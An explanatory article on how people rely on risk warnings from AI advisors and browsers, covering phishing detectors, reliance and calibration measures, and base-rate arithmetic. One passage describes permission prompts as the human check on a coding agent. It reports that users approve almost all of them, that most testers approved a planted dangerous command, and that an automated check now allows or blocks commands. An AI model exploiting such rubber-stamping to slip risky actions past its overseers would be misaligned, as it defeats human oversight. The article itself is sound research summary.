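# How Risk Warnings from AI Advisors Shape User Reliance and Calibration

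## What an AI risk advisor does and how reliance on it is measured

An AI risk advisor is a system that judges whether something is dangerous and tells a person the result. In a common case in 2026, someone gets a text message about a missed delivery, with a link for choosing a new date. They don't remember ordering anything, so they paste the message into a chatbot and ask whether it is a scam. The chatbot examines the wording and the link, then gives its verdict on that one message: safe, risky, or a scam. The person then opens the link or deletes the message. The exchange protects them only if they respond sensibly to the verdict, which includes going against it when it is wrong.

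The delivery text is an example of phishing, a fraud in which the attacker poses as someone the victim trusts (a courier, a bank, an employer) to get a password, a card number or a payment. The message usually links to a copy of a real login or payment page, and whatever the victim types there goes to the attacker. Gen (2026), the security company that owns the Norton brand, lists the common signs as impersonation, pressure to act quickly and requests for sensitive information. No single sign is conclusive, because real couriers send texts with links and real banks write urgently about odd payments. Any person or machine judging such messages will therefore sometimes mistake a real message for phishing and sometimes miss a fraudulent one.

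### The main forms in 2026

Some advisors respond only when asked, so the people who use them already have a doubt. Gen put its scam detector, Norton Genie, into ChatGPT in March 2026 and into Claude in June, and the missed-delivery text is among the company's sample questions. As Gen describes it, Genie checks the language of a message for urgency and impersonation, expands the link, inspects the site behind it and looks up the domain's reputation. It then gives the user an explanation and a next step, such as not replying. Scamwise, a free service from the company Savi, works in much the same way. Pogorelec (2026), in *Product showcase*, tried it on three items. It rated an email impersonating a Croatian government agency "Definitely a scam", a real company's website "Definitely legitimate", and a phone number from Mali "Indeterminate".

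WhatsApp's Scam Alert can warn people who may not suspect a scam. This optional feature uses a small model on the phone to check messages from people outside the user's contacts. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, trained the model on patterns in scam conversations that users had reported (Meta, 2026). After a limited beta in August, the company began a wider rollout in December, starting in countries where English is widely spoken, according to *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts* (Pogorelec, 2026). A warning pauses the chat and shows where the sender is messaging from and whether the two people share any groups. The recipient can block or report the sender, or mark the chat as trusted, which removes the warning and stops Scam Alert from flagging that chat again. Most messages produce no warning, and a user who has switched the feature on may well take that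 to mean they are safe, although Scam Alert never labels anything "safe".

Security staff in large organisations use another kind of advisor, which sorts a queue of alerts. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent classifies each alert as a real threat or a false alarm and writes out its reasons. It leaves real threats open for an analyst and closes false alarms. A "safe" verdict is therefore usually final unless an analyst reviews the closed alerts.

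Coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on the user's computer, alert users to possible danger through permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Such prompts are an unusual form of risk advice because they appear before harmless and destructive commands alike, with no verdict, so the user has to judge the risk. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and many seem to treat the agent's proposal as a sign that the action is safe. In August 2026, the company's Pro, Max and Team plans began using an automated check by default, which allows or blocks commands, mostly without asking the user.

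Much of the evidence on how people respond to warnings comes from an older automated advisor, the web browser, and particularly from its certificate warning. When a browser opens a page over an encrypted connection (the "https" in the address), the site has to prove its identity using a protocol called TLS, which many people still call SSL, after its predecessor. The site sends a certificate, a file that ties its name to a cryptographic key and is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that the browser's maker trusts to vouch for sites. The browser checks the signature, the name and the expiry date. If a check fails, it shows a full-page warning, usually with a less prominent way to continue. The cause may be an attacker who has placed a machine between the user and the site to read the traffic, a site owner who forgot to renew the certificate, or a laptop with the wrong date.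 The browser often cannot distinguish between these causes, and the user has even less information.

### Verdict, truth and response

In the simplest case, the advisor's verdict is either "dangerous" or "safe" (silence counts as "safe"), and the item is actually either dangerous or safe. This gives four combinations, and in each the user can follow the advisor or go against it.

| Verdict | Truth | Name | User follows the verdict | User goes against it |
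|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | Correct warning | Avoids the threat | Under-reliance: walks into the threat |
| Dangerous | Harmless | False alarm | Over-reliance: gives up something legitimate | Rightly continues |
| Safe | Harmless | Correct clearance | Rightly continues | Under-reliance: wastes time or loses the item |
| Safe | Dangerous | Missed threat | Over-reliance: walks into the threat | Catches the advisor's mistake |

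Over-reliance is following the advisor when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both errors occur whether the verdict is "safe" or a warning. A customer who deletes a real courier's message because of a false alarm has over-relied, although people tend to picture over-reliance as believing a false "safe". The false-alarm error does less harm and is much harder to notice, because the parcel just goes back to the depot.

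*SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, reports that one agent missed 14 of 475 real threats and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless alerts. Its detection rate, the share of dangerous items that draw a warning, was therefore 97%, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that draw one, was 27%.

Neither figure is the one a user needs when a warning appears. The user wants to know how likely it is that this warning is correct, and that depends on the base rate, the share of all judged items that are really dangerous. With detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

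P(dangerous, given a warning) = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

P(harmless, given "safe") = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *d*)*b*)

In the benchmark the base rate was 60%, which is very high. The agent issued 546 warnings and 461 of them were correct, or 84%. Of its 248 "safe" verdicts, 234 were correct, or 94%. Suppose the same agent worked through 1,000 items with a base rate of 12%, roughly what Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, found among emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. It would catch about 116 of the 120 threats and raise about 234 false alarms. Only a third of its warnings would now be correct, while more than 99% of its "safe" verdicts would be. (This assumes that the error rates carry over, which they may not. In the benchmark the agent correctly dismissed 83% of harmless alerts about misconfiguration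 but only 61% of those about brute-force attacks, in which someone tries password after password.)

People find it hard to work out from a test's error rates how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard medical example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease, yet physicians often give the detection rate when asked for that probability. An advisor can spare its users the calculation by stating how often each type of verdict is correct. Bono did this in an email triage trial, telling analysts that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were correct about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%.

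The oldest measure of how users respond is the clickthrough rate, the share of warnings they override. Adherence is the share they obey, or one minus the clickthrough rate. Both are easy to log, and studies of browser warnings use them routinely. The clickthrough rate counts two cells of the table together, ignored correct warnings and ignored false alarms, so a low rate is not necessarily a sign of success. In the 12% example above, a user who could recognise every false alarm would override two thirds of the warnings and be right each time. The rate also leaves out the cases where the advisor's verdict is "safe".

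Separating those cells requires knowing the truth about each item, which product data rarely contain. Meta counts how often Scam Alert's warnings appear and how often users respond by trusting the sender or by blocking and reporting, and it uses those responses to estimate the false-alarm rate. This is a reasonable proxy for a company that has chosen not to see the messages, but it assumes that users judge senders correctly. If a victim marks a convincing scammer as trusted, Meta counts that response as evidence of a false alarm.

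A 97% approval rate is hard to interpret by itself because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. To address this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Every approval in this test was an error, so the approval rate measures how often testers made a mistake.

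### Measuring reliance in experiments

Even when the truth is known, a user who agrees with the advisor may not have relied on it. Someone who had already spotted the fake courier would have deleted the text anyway. Most laboratory studies therefore use the judge-advisor framework, a design from research on human advice in which the participant makes a first decision, sees the advice, then makes a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used such a sequence.

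An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of measure. A user judges whether each of 100 messages is a scam. The user's first answer matches the advisor's on 70 messages, and the user keeps all 70 answers, of which 65 are right and 5 are wrong. The two disagree on the other 30. Because there are only two possible answers, either the advisor or the user must be right each time. Suppose the advisor is right on 20 and the user on 10. The user switches to the advisor's answer on 12 of the 20 and on 3 of the 10.

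| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice | 85 of 100 |
| Switch fraction | Disagreements in which the user adopts the advice | 15 of 30 |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches when only the advisor was right | 12 of 20 |
| Relative self-reliance | Refusals to switch when only the user was right | 7 of 10 |
| Over-reliance, all cases | Wrong advice that matches the final decision | 8 of 15 |
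| Over-reliance, disagreements only | Wrong advice that the user switches to | 3 of 10 |
| Under-reliance, all cases | Correct advice that the user rejects | 8 of 85 |
| Under-reliance, disagreements only | Correct advice that the user does not switch to | 8 of 20 |

The same behaviour gives an over-reliance rate of 53% and an under-reliance rate of 9% when all cases are counted, but 30% and 40% when only disagreements are counted. The user looks too trusting on the first count and, if anything, too stubborn on the second. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the studies counted all cases and ten used the pair of relative measures, which would both equal 1 for an ideal user. Von Felten and colleagues prefer the relative measures, arguing that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the user and the AI agreed to begin with. Their reasoning about reliance is sound, but the relative measures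 exclude the 5 messages on which both were wrong, and a scam that fools both the user and the advisor still harms the user.

When the advisor gives a number instead of a label, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the AI's. If a user first puts the chance of a scam at 20%, sees the advisor's estimate of 80%, and settles on 50%, they have moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. Like the agreement and switch fractions, the weight of advice doesn't measure whether people should have moved toward the AI's answer.

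All of these measures concern behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking users about it. A user may distrust an advisor and still follow it for lack of anything better. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way. A more practical limit is that the participants were novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers, in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. About half of the papers acknowledged that the tasks did not match their participants' expertise or stakes.

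### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. Applied to the advisor, it means that stated probabilities match outcomes. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an overconfident weather model, where it rains on only 70% of the days for which the model gives a 90% chance of rain. Language models are also overconfident, particularly about their own output. In the tests of *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), some wrong answers got a confidence near zero when they came from the user and up to 60% when they came from the model itself. A chatbot that has just called a message safe may therefore overstate its confidence when asked how sure it is.

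A user is calibrated when they rely on the advisor as much as its accuracy on that kind of case warrants. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses that calibration is a relation between the user and the system's actual capability under the conditions the user meets, so a trust score alone cannot show whether a user is calibrated.

An advisor's probabilities can be calibrated when a user's reliance on it is not, and the reverse. Suppose an advisor labels 200 messages safe. It gives 100 delivery notices a 95% probability of being safe, and 95 turn out harmless. It gives 100 bank messages a 60% probability, and 60 turn out harmless. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But a user who notices only the word "safe" and opens every link will meet 5 scams among the delivery notices and 40 among the bank messages. This user's reliance is uncalibrated because they trust the label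 completely in both groups, although it is much less accurate for bank messages. Now suppose the advisor states 95% for all 200 messages and the outcomes are the same. Its probabilities are then poorly calibrated, because only 155 of the messages (77.5%) are harmless. But a user who has learned that the advisor is poor on bank messages, and who opens the delivery links and phones the bank about the rest, relies on it about as well as anyone could.

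Experiments with people show the first of these mismatches. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave medical doctors a simulated diagnostic assistant that always displayed its confidence, which was set to match its accuracy. The doctors rated their trust in the assistant after each of 30 cases. When their trust was high, they went on to accept 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they went on to reject 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

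Nizri and colleagues tested whether better probabilities would bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts. They recalibrated a rain model, which cut the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequency of rain from about 9 percentage points to under 1, then asked people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Recalibration alone was not enough, but a further adjustment based on prospect theory raised the correlation between forecasts and decisions. Prospect theory is an account of choice under risk in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If people treat a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the adjusted system displays 90% when the real chance is 80%. The advisor's displayed probabilities are then no longer calibrated, a loss the researchers accepted to get behaviour that fits the real odds. Participants' reported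 trust did not differ between the versions. It is doubtful whether a security product should adjust its probabilities this way, since some users will take the number literally.

Language models often don't display a numerical confidence level, so users infer the model's confidence from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between a model's internal confidence and people's confidence in its answers. They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all much older than the models now in use, and found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations.

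Vendors commonly address the advisor's fallibility with a disclaimer, a notice that the advisor may be wrong. A warning is about something outside the advisor, such as a message or a website. For example, "This text looks like a scam" is a warning, while Norton's app store page carries a disclaimer that Genie may not be able to tell whether a message is a scam, depending on its content. The two can have opposite effects, because a warning gives the user a reason to be cautious about the message and a disclaimer gives a reason to discount the warning. A disclaimer that is the same for every verdict also doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. If it has any effect, it lowers reliance on correct and incorrect verdicts alike, which may reduce over-reliance but adds to under-reliance. Scamwise's "Indeterminate" for the phone number from Mali is more useful, because it marks a particular case where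 the advisor has little to offer and directs the user to verify the caller some other way.

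## What browser-warning experiments found about clickthrough and design

### The laboratory studies

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews early experiments in which browser warnings seemed almost useless. In 2006 Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 people to tell real websites from fakes, and the last site triggered a certificate warning. Fifteen of the 22 quickly clicked through without reading it, although they knew they should be looking for signs of fraud. Only one could later tell the researchers what the warning had said.

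In 2009 Sunshine and colleagues had 100 people look up information on their bank's website and on a university library's website, with a certificate warning appearing before each. Among Internet Explorer 7 users, 90% clicked through at the bank and 100% at the library. For Firefox 2 the rates were 90% and 95%. The choice of site made little difference, even though an attacker can do far more harm at a bank. The browser's design made a larger difference, with rates of 55% and 60% for Firefox 3, which had a new full-page warning.

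Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, got a more encouraging result with phishing warnings. They told 60 people the study was about online shopping, and had them buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a fake email from the shop, threatening to cancel the order unless the buyer followed a link. Fifty-eight of the 60 followed at least one link. Whether they then gave away their login details depended heavily on the warning.

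| Warning | Participants | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

An active warning interrupts users and makes them choose whether to leave or continue. The passive warning was a small box that took up to five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing by then dismissed it by accident. Half the participants who saw Internet Explorer's active warning thought they had seen it before, probably because the browser used a similar page for certificate problems, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. "Oh, I always ignore those," one participant explained. The warning still protected two others who never read it. They thought the website was broken, so they closed the page, went back to the email and clicked the link again, four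 or five times.

People have reasons to click through a warning in a laboratory that they don't have at home. They want to finish the task, and they assume the researchers won't let them come to harm. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, some participants logged into a bank with their own passwords and others played a role with invented ones. Overall, 53% clicked through a certificate warning, but only 36% of those using their own accounts did. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the 2009 experiment with a more representative group, 80% of Firefox users clicked through the warning on the bank's website. Afterwards, 46% of the participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task.

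### Warnings in real use

Akhawe and Felt measured how people responded to browser warnings on their own computers. They added counters to Firefox and Chrome that recorded each warning and whether the user continued past it. Between late April and early July 2013, they collected data on 25.4 million warnings about malware (harmful software), phishing and certificates from users who had agreed to share usage statistics.

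| Clickthrough rate | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware warning | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing warning | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate warning | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed five of the six warnings most of the time. The malware and phishing figures are the easiest to interpret. Both browsers relied on Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites, which had so few mistakes that nearly every click past one of these warnings led somewhere harmful. Certificate warnings often have harmless causes, so a click past one is not necessarily an error.

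Akhawe and Felt concluded that Chrome's users were responding to the information in its certificate warnings. Chrome named the fault in the warning's main text, and the clickthrough rate varied with the fault, from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for one from an issuer the browser didn't trust. Firefox named the fault only in a later dialog, where the share of users who confirmed their decision to continue stayed between about 78% and 88% whatever the fault. This comparison is limited because anyone who reached the Firefox dialog had already decided to continue. Few users sought more detail than the main page gave them. They clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of its certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the "Technical Details".

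Users also decided quickly. Among Chrome users who saw a certificate warning, 47% of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, and 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds.

Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux gives no extra protection to someone who types a password into a fake page, though it has less malware than Windows, which might justify some confidence about malware warnings.

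The certificate figure for Firefox needs some care because it comes from only 10,976 warnings, all seen by people testing a pre-release version, whereas the Chrome figure comes from millions. Akhawe and Felt had to use this smaller sample because their first counter included warnings inside embedded frames, which pages use to show content from elsewhere. The clickthrough rate with those included was 4.3%, which may be low because many users didn't notice the warnings in the frames. A system that counts every warning without a click as obeyed will overstate adherence when users don't see the warnings.

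### Why Chrome users clicked through twice as often

Chrome's certificate warning had a clickthrough rate 37 percentage points higher than Firefox's. Design may explain some of the gap, since Firefox's warning showed a picture of a policeman, had the word "untrusted" in its title and took three clicks to bypass, whereas Chrome's took one. But the two browsers may also have attracted different users, and they differed in ways that affected the count.

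Chrome did not let users bypass certificate warnings for some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Warnings that could not be bypassed made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's, and Akhawe and Felt excluded them from the clickthrough rate. If people are more cautious on such sites, the exclusion removed many cases in which Chrome users would have turned back. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. Firefox also remembered an override by default, while Chrome repeated the warning at each visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times would therefore have a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

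*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) isolated the effect of design by showing Chrome's and Firefox's warnings to users of the same browser. In August 2013, a small share of Chrome users were randomly assigned to the standard warning or one of six alternatives. Three alternatives added a picture to Chrome's warning, and the other three were a near-exact replica of Firefox's warning and two variations on it. Users saw 130,754 of these warnings over ten days.

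| Warning shown in Chrome | Clickthrough rate |
|---|---|
| Standard Chrome warning | 67.9% |
| Standard, with a policeman | 68.9% |
| Standard, with a criminal | 66.5% |
| Standard, with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Replica of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| Replica without the human figure | 55.9% |
| Replica in Google's colours and button style | 55.8% |

The replica of Firefox's warning lowered Chrome's clickthrough rate by 12 points, about a third of the 37-point gap between the browsers. It left out Firefox's final pop-up, which asked users to confirm the exception and at which 15% of them turned back. If Chrome users had turned back at the same rate, the pop-up would have removed another 8 points (15% of 56.1), and design would account for 20 of the 37 points, or just over half. The experiment measured only the 12-point drop, so the higher estimate depends on the pop-up working equally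 well in Chrome.

A rough calculation suggests that little of the gap remains unexplained. Reducing the replica's 56.1% clickthrough rate by 15% to account for the pop-up, and assuming users would have obeyed every warning that Chrome did not let them bypass, gives a rate of about 38%, close to Firefox's 33%. That assumption likely overstates the drop, but the calculation also ignores saved exceptions, which would narrow the gap further.

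Most of the individual design ideas had no effect. Felt and colleagues had included pictures of a policeman and a criminal because earlier research had found that people behave more cooperatively near images of watching eyes. The policeman had no such effect, and the criminal lowered the clickthrough rate by only 1.4 percentage points, perhaps by frightening people slightly. Google's house style made no difference either. Of the people who took the first step past the replica, 98% also took the second, so the extra click deterred almost no one. Having ruled out these features, the researchers suspected that the wording, the layout or the choice of default button made the difference.

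### Opinionated design

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to replace Chrome's certificate warning with one that people would understand, or at least obey if they didn't understand it. They rewrote the text in plain language and used what they called opinionated design, visual cues that promote the recommended choice, so that even people who didn't read the warning could see what to do.

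| Feature | Old warning (Chrome 36) | New warning (Chrome 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" | "Your connection is not private" |
| School grade needed to read it | 11.0 | 6.6 |
| Technical explanation | In the main text | Behind an "Advanced" link |
| Safe choice | As prominent as the risky one | Bright blue button |
| Risky choice | As prominent as the safe one | Dark grey text link, hidden until the user clicks "Advanced" |

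Because the new warning changed both words and appearance, the researchers also tested a hybrid with the new text in the old layout. A fourth version had the new text and design on a yellow background instead of grey. They ran all four for a month in 2014 among users of pre-release versions of Chrome, with 4,000 to 4,700 warnings for each.

| Version | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
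| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design (grey) | 58.3% |
| New text, new design (yellow) | 53.3% |

The new text raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, and the new design raised it by another 26. Yellow, a conventional colour for caution, did worse than grey. When Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, adherence among users who shared statistics rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% around the end of the year. Each figure is based on more than 20 million warnings. This before-and-after comparison could reflect some other change in the browser or the web, but it agrees closely with the randomised experiment.

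The experiment tested the whole design at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the blue button and how much from hiding the way through. The earlier finding about the second click doesn't settle this, because it covers only people who had already clicked once to get past the warning, not those who saw no button for continuing and gave up. Some of those who gave up may not have realised that they could continue. In the 2009 laboratory study, a few participants found Firefox's warning so hard to get past that they asked to switch browsers. Felt and colleagues couldn't directly count such users in Chrome, but they monitored the help centre and found no complaints from people who couldn't find the link.

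The researchers were much less successful at making the warning understandable. They collected 7,537 answers to short online surveys, each showing the text of one browser's warning, to test whether people understood that the threat was an eavesdropper on the connection to one particular site. One question asked whether a person who ignored the warning while checking email risked having a hacker read the email or getting malware on the computer. With Chrome's old text, 37.7% chose correctly. With the new text, 49.2% did, which is no better than guessing. Another question asked which information a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% correctly picked bank statements. Most chose "All of the above", which included documents on the user's own computer.

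Respondents did better at judging false alarms. They thought an attack was more likely when the warning appeared during online banking than while someone was watching films, which is sound reasoning because banks seldom misconfigure their websites. But respondents reasoned this way with every browser's text, so the result can't be attributed to the rewrite.

Felt and colleagues followed the published advice on warnings and found that parts of it conflicted. A short, jargon-free text has little room to be specific about who the attacker is and what they could see. The researchers chose brevity, and suggested that a longer or more technical text might have taught people more.

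Adherence therefore rose without much improvement in understanding, and there is no evidence that users became better at telling real attacks from expired certificates. The redesign must have protected some people from attacks and turned others away from safe sites. This may be a good trade for certificate warnings, because users usually can't tell the difference. It would be a worse one where the user knows something the advisor doesn't, such as whether they have ordered a parcel.

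### Warnings placed at the link

A browser's phishing warning appears after the user has read the email, believed it and clicked. *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (Petelka, Zou and Schaub, 2019) tested whether an earlier warning, beside the suspicious link, would work better. The researchers gave 701 people recruited online an inbox of ten emails and asked whether the links worked. Three of the emails contained a phishing link.

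The researchers' warning showed the link's real address, which phishing emails often hide behind text such as "Click here". Half of the versions also used "forced attention", which disabled the link in the email, so anyone who wanted to continue had to click the real address inside the warning. Some versions appeared as soon as the email opened, and others only when the mouse pointer was over the link. They compared these with a banner at the top of the email, a full-page browser warning and no warning at all.

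| Warning | Clickthrough rate on phishing links |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Banner above the email | 44.0% |
| At the link, always visible | 33.7% |
| At the link, on hover | 30.4% |
| At the link, always visible, forced attention | 15.6% |
| Full-page browser warning | 11.8% |
| At the link, on hover, forced attention | 8.7% |

Moving the warning from the banner to the link lowered the clickthrough rate by 10 to 14 points. Forcing attention to the warning had a larger effect, lowering the rate by another 18 to 22 points. Whether the warning appeared at once or on hover made no significant difference. People who saw the banner spent longer hovering over the phishing links, apparently trying to work out which one it referred to, but often clicked anyway.

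Petelka and colleagues suspected that the task caused the browser warning's low clickthrough rate. A participant who is asked whether a link works and lands on a full-page warning already has an answer and no reason to continue. The same doubt applies to forced attention, which disables the original link. A participant could reasonably report that the link didn't work and move on, whereas someone who wants to see a payment has a reason to click the address in the warning.

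The 2019 experiment included no false alarms. In *Restricting the Link* (2025), Petelka, Berens and colleagues put a warning on one harmless email as well as on three phishing emails. Their 1,320 participants saw warnings with forced attention (renamed "focused attention"), a delay of two to five seconds before the link became active, both, or neither. Forced attention lowered clickthrough more than a delay did, and the combination lowered it further. Both measures also deterred people from clicking the harmless link, although those who had to wait were slightly more likely to click it. Making a risky action harder seems to reduce it whether or not the warning is right, much as Chrome's redesign presumably did.

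As in earlier experiments, being in a study affected how participants behaved. Fifty-nine percent said they had clicked on links because they felt safe doing so in a research study. Clicking a phishing link also took participants to the real company's website, and 131 people said they trusted the warnings less or clicked through later ones as a result.

The ranking was different in a workplace study. In *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,044 accounts at a German university hospital and compared 11 protective measures. They counted how many people began to use the fake login page, because many who click a link go no further. Across the 12 emails in a companion study, click rates were 9 to 23 percentage points higher than rates on this stricter measure.

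| Measure | Reduction in use of the fake login page |
|---|---|
| Delivery to the spam folder, or an explicit phishing banner | 81% to 94% |
| Links disabled | 61% |
| "External" tag in both the subject line and the sender field | 58% |
| "External" tag as a banner | 53% |
| Warning page after the click | 44% |
| "External" tag in only one of those fields | No significant effect |

Banners were the least effective warnings in the 2019 experiment but among the most effective measures in the hospital, while the warning page fell from near the top to near the bottom. The different tasks probably explain part of this. Hospital staff were reading their email for work, with no instruction to test links, and a banner that called the message phishing gave them a reason to abandon it at once. The reversal makes the ranking from the inbox experiments hard to rely on, but it doesn't prove that a banner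 is the better place for a warning, because the warnings also differed in wording and appearance.

An "external" tag marks every email from outside the organisation, dangerous or not, and leaves the reader to judge the risk. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that explicit warnings were more effective, but these depend on a system that has first identified the email as phishing. Permission prompts in coding agents have the same limitation as the tag, because they also leave the judgment to the user.

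### From browsers to AI advisors

Opinionated design works because the browser controls access to the page. It can stop the page from loading, show the safe choice as a blue button and put the option to proceed behind a link. Some AI advisors have similar control. WhatsApp's Scam Alert pauses the chat, and a coding agent waits for approval before it runs a command, so their developers can make the safer choice easier.

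When someone asks a chatbot about a text message concerning a delivery, the chatbot usually has no such control. It can call the message a scam, but the link still works in the messaging app, where the user will see it again without the chatbot's warning. The chatbot can change only the text of its answer, and new text alone raised adherence to Chrome's warnings by only 1.2 points.

Chrome's 62% adherence rate probably understates how often people will follow a chatbot's warning about a message they asked it to check. Chrome's warning interrupted users on their way to a website, and many barely read it. Someone who pastes a message into a chatbot is waiting for the answer and already has doubts, so they may be more willing to believe that the message is dangerous. Some would have deleted it without any advice.

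The browser researchers could learn a lot from small changes because everyone in a group saw the same warning. An AI advisor generates new wording for each answer. Its developer can measure average adherence across many conversations, but the average may hide large differences between blunt and hedged answers, and a model update may change how warnings are phrased without anyone intending it. Free-form prose also lacks a visual cue to how serious the danger is, so a severe warning and a mild one can look the same at a glance. Chrome's designers reserved a red background for malware and phishing so that people wouldn't confuse those warnings with the less reliable certificate warning. Some of Egelman's participants had confused them and lost their passwords in the simulated attack. A fixed label above an AI advisor's text would restore the cue and give researchers something constant to test.

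Felt and colleagues struggled to write warning text that was short enough for anyone to read and still suited every faulty certificate on the web. A chatbot can avoid this constraint by giving a one-line verdict about a particular message and leaving the details for a follow-up question. Hardly any browser users asked for more information, but the information available to them was mostly general. In the 2019 inbox experiment, ten of the 89 participants who suggested improvements wanted to know why that specific link or email was suspicious, and some people had clicked on phishing links because they were curious about where they led. An advisor that has already inspected the site could answer both questions.

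Warnings also differ in frequency, which may put an AI advisor at a disadvantage. Most Chrome users saw a certificate warning once a month or less, which may be one reason the redesign kept its effect for months. A programmer working with a coding agent can see as many permission prompts in a few minutes as those users saw certificate warnings over those months.

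## False alarms, base rates and the threshold for warning

A browser or messaging app that checks everything a person opens will examine far more harmless items than dangerous ones, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm false alarms and missed dangers each cause, and on how people treat an advisor after it has been wrong.

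### Why an accurate advisor can issue mostly false alarms

Suppose that one website in 1,000 is dangerous. An advisor warns about 95% of the dangerous sites and mistakenly about 1.2% of the harmless ones. Over 100,000 sites, it would give these results:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,199 | 98,701 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,294 | 98,706 | 100,000 |

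Only 95 of the 1,294 warnings, or about 7%, are correct. Yet the advisor classifies 98.8% of all sites correctly, a figure that a vendor could truthfully advertise. An advisor that never warned would score 99.9%, so overall accuracy means little when threats are rare.

If the advisor caught every dangerous site, the share of its warnings that are correct would rise only from 7.3% to 7.7%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1.2% to 0.12% instead would raise that share to 44%.

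The calculation is easier in odds. A warning multiplies the odds of danger by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.95 / 0.012, or about 79. The odds start at 1 to 999, so after a warning they are 79 to 999, and danger is still unlikely. The same multiplier has a very different effect when the odds start higher:

| Share of items that are dangerous | Warnings that are correct | "Safe" verdicts that are wrong |
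|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 1 in 198,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 1 in 180 |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 1 in 21 |

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a message is a scam already has a reason to suspect it, which puts the message in the lower rows. Emails that employees report as suspicious give some idea of the base rate, although it varies widely. Bono's figure for Microsoft was about 12%. In the large, long-running phishing experiment described in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), 68% of employees' reports were correct, according to KnowBe4's *New EU Phishing Study Shows That Crowd-sourcing Phishing Defense Is Successful*. With the error rates above, 91% of the advisor's warnings would be correct at a base rate of 12%, and 99% at a base rate of 68%.

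Those figures are probably too favourable, because the error rates are unlikely to stay the same. Harmless messages that make people suspicious tend to look like scams, and the same features may trigger false alarms from an advisor. If its false-alarm rate on such messages were 12% instead of 1.2%, only 52% of its warnings would be correct at the Microsoft base rate, though that is still seven times the figure for the advisor that checks every site.

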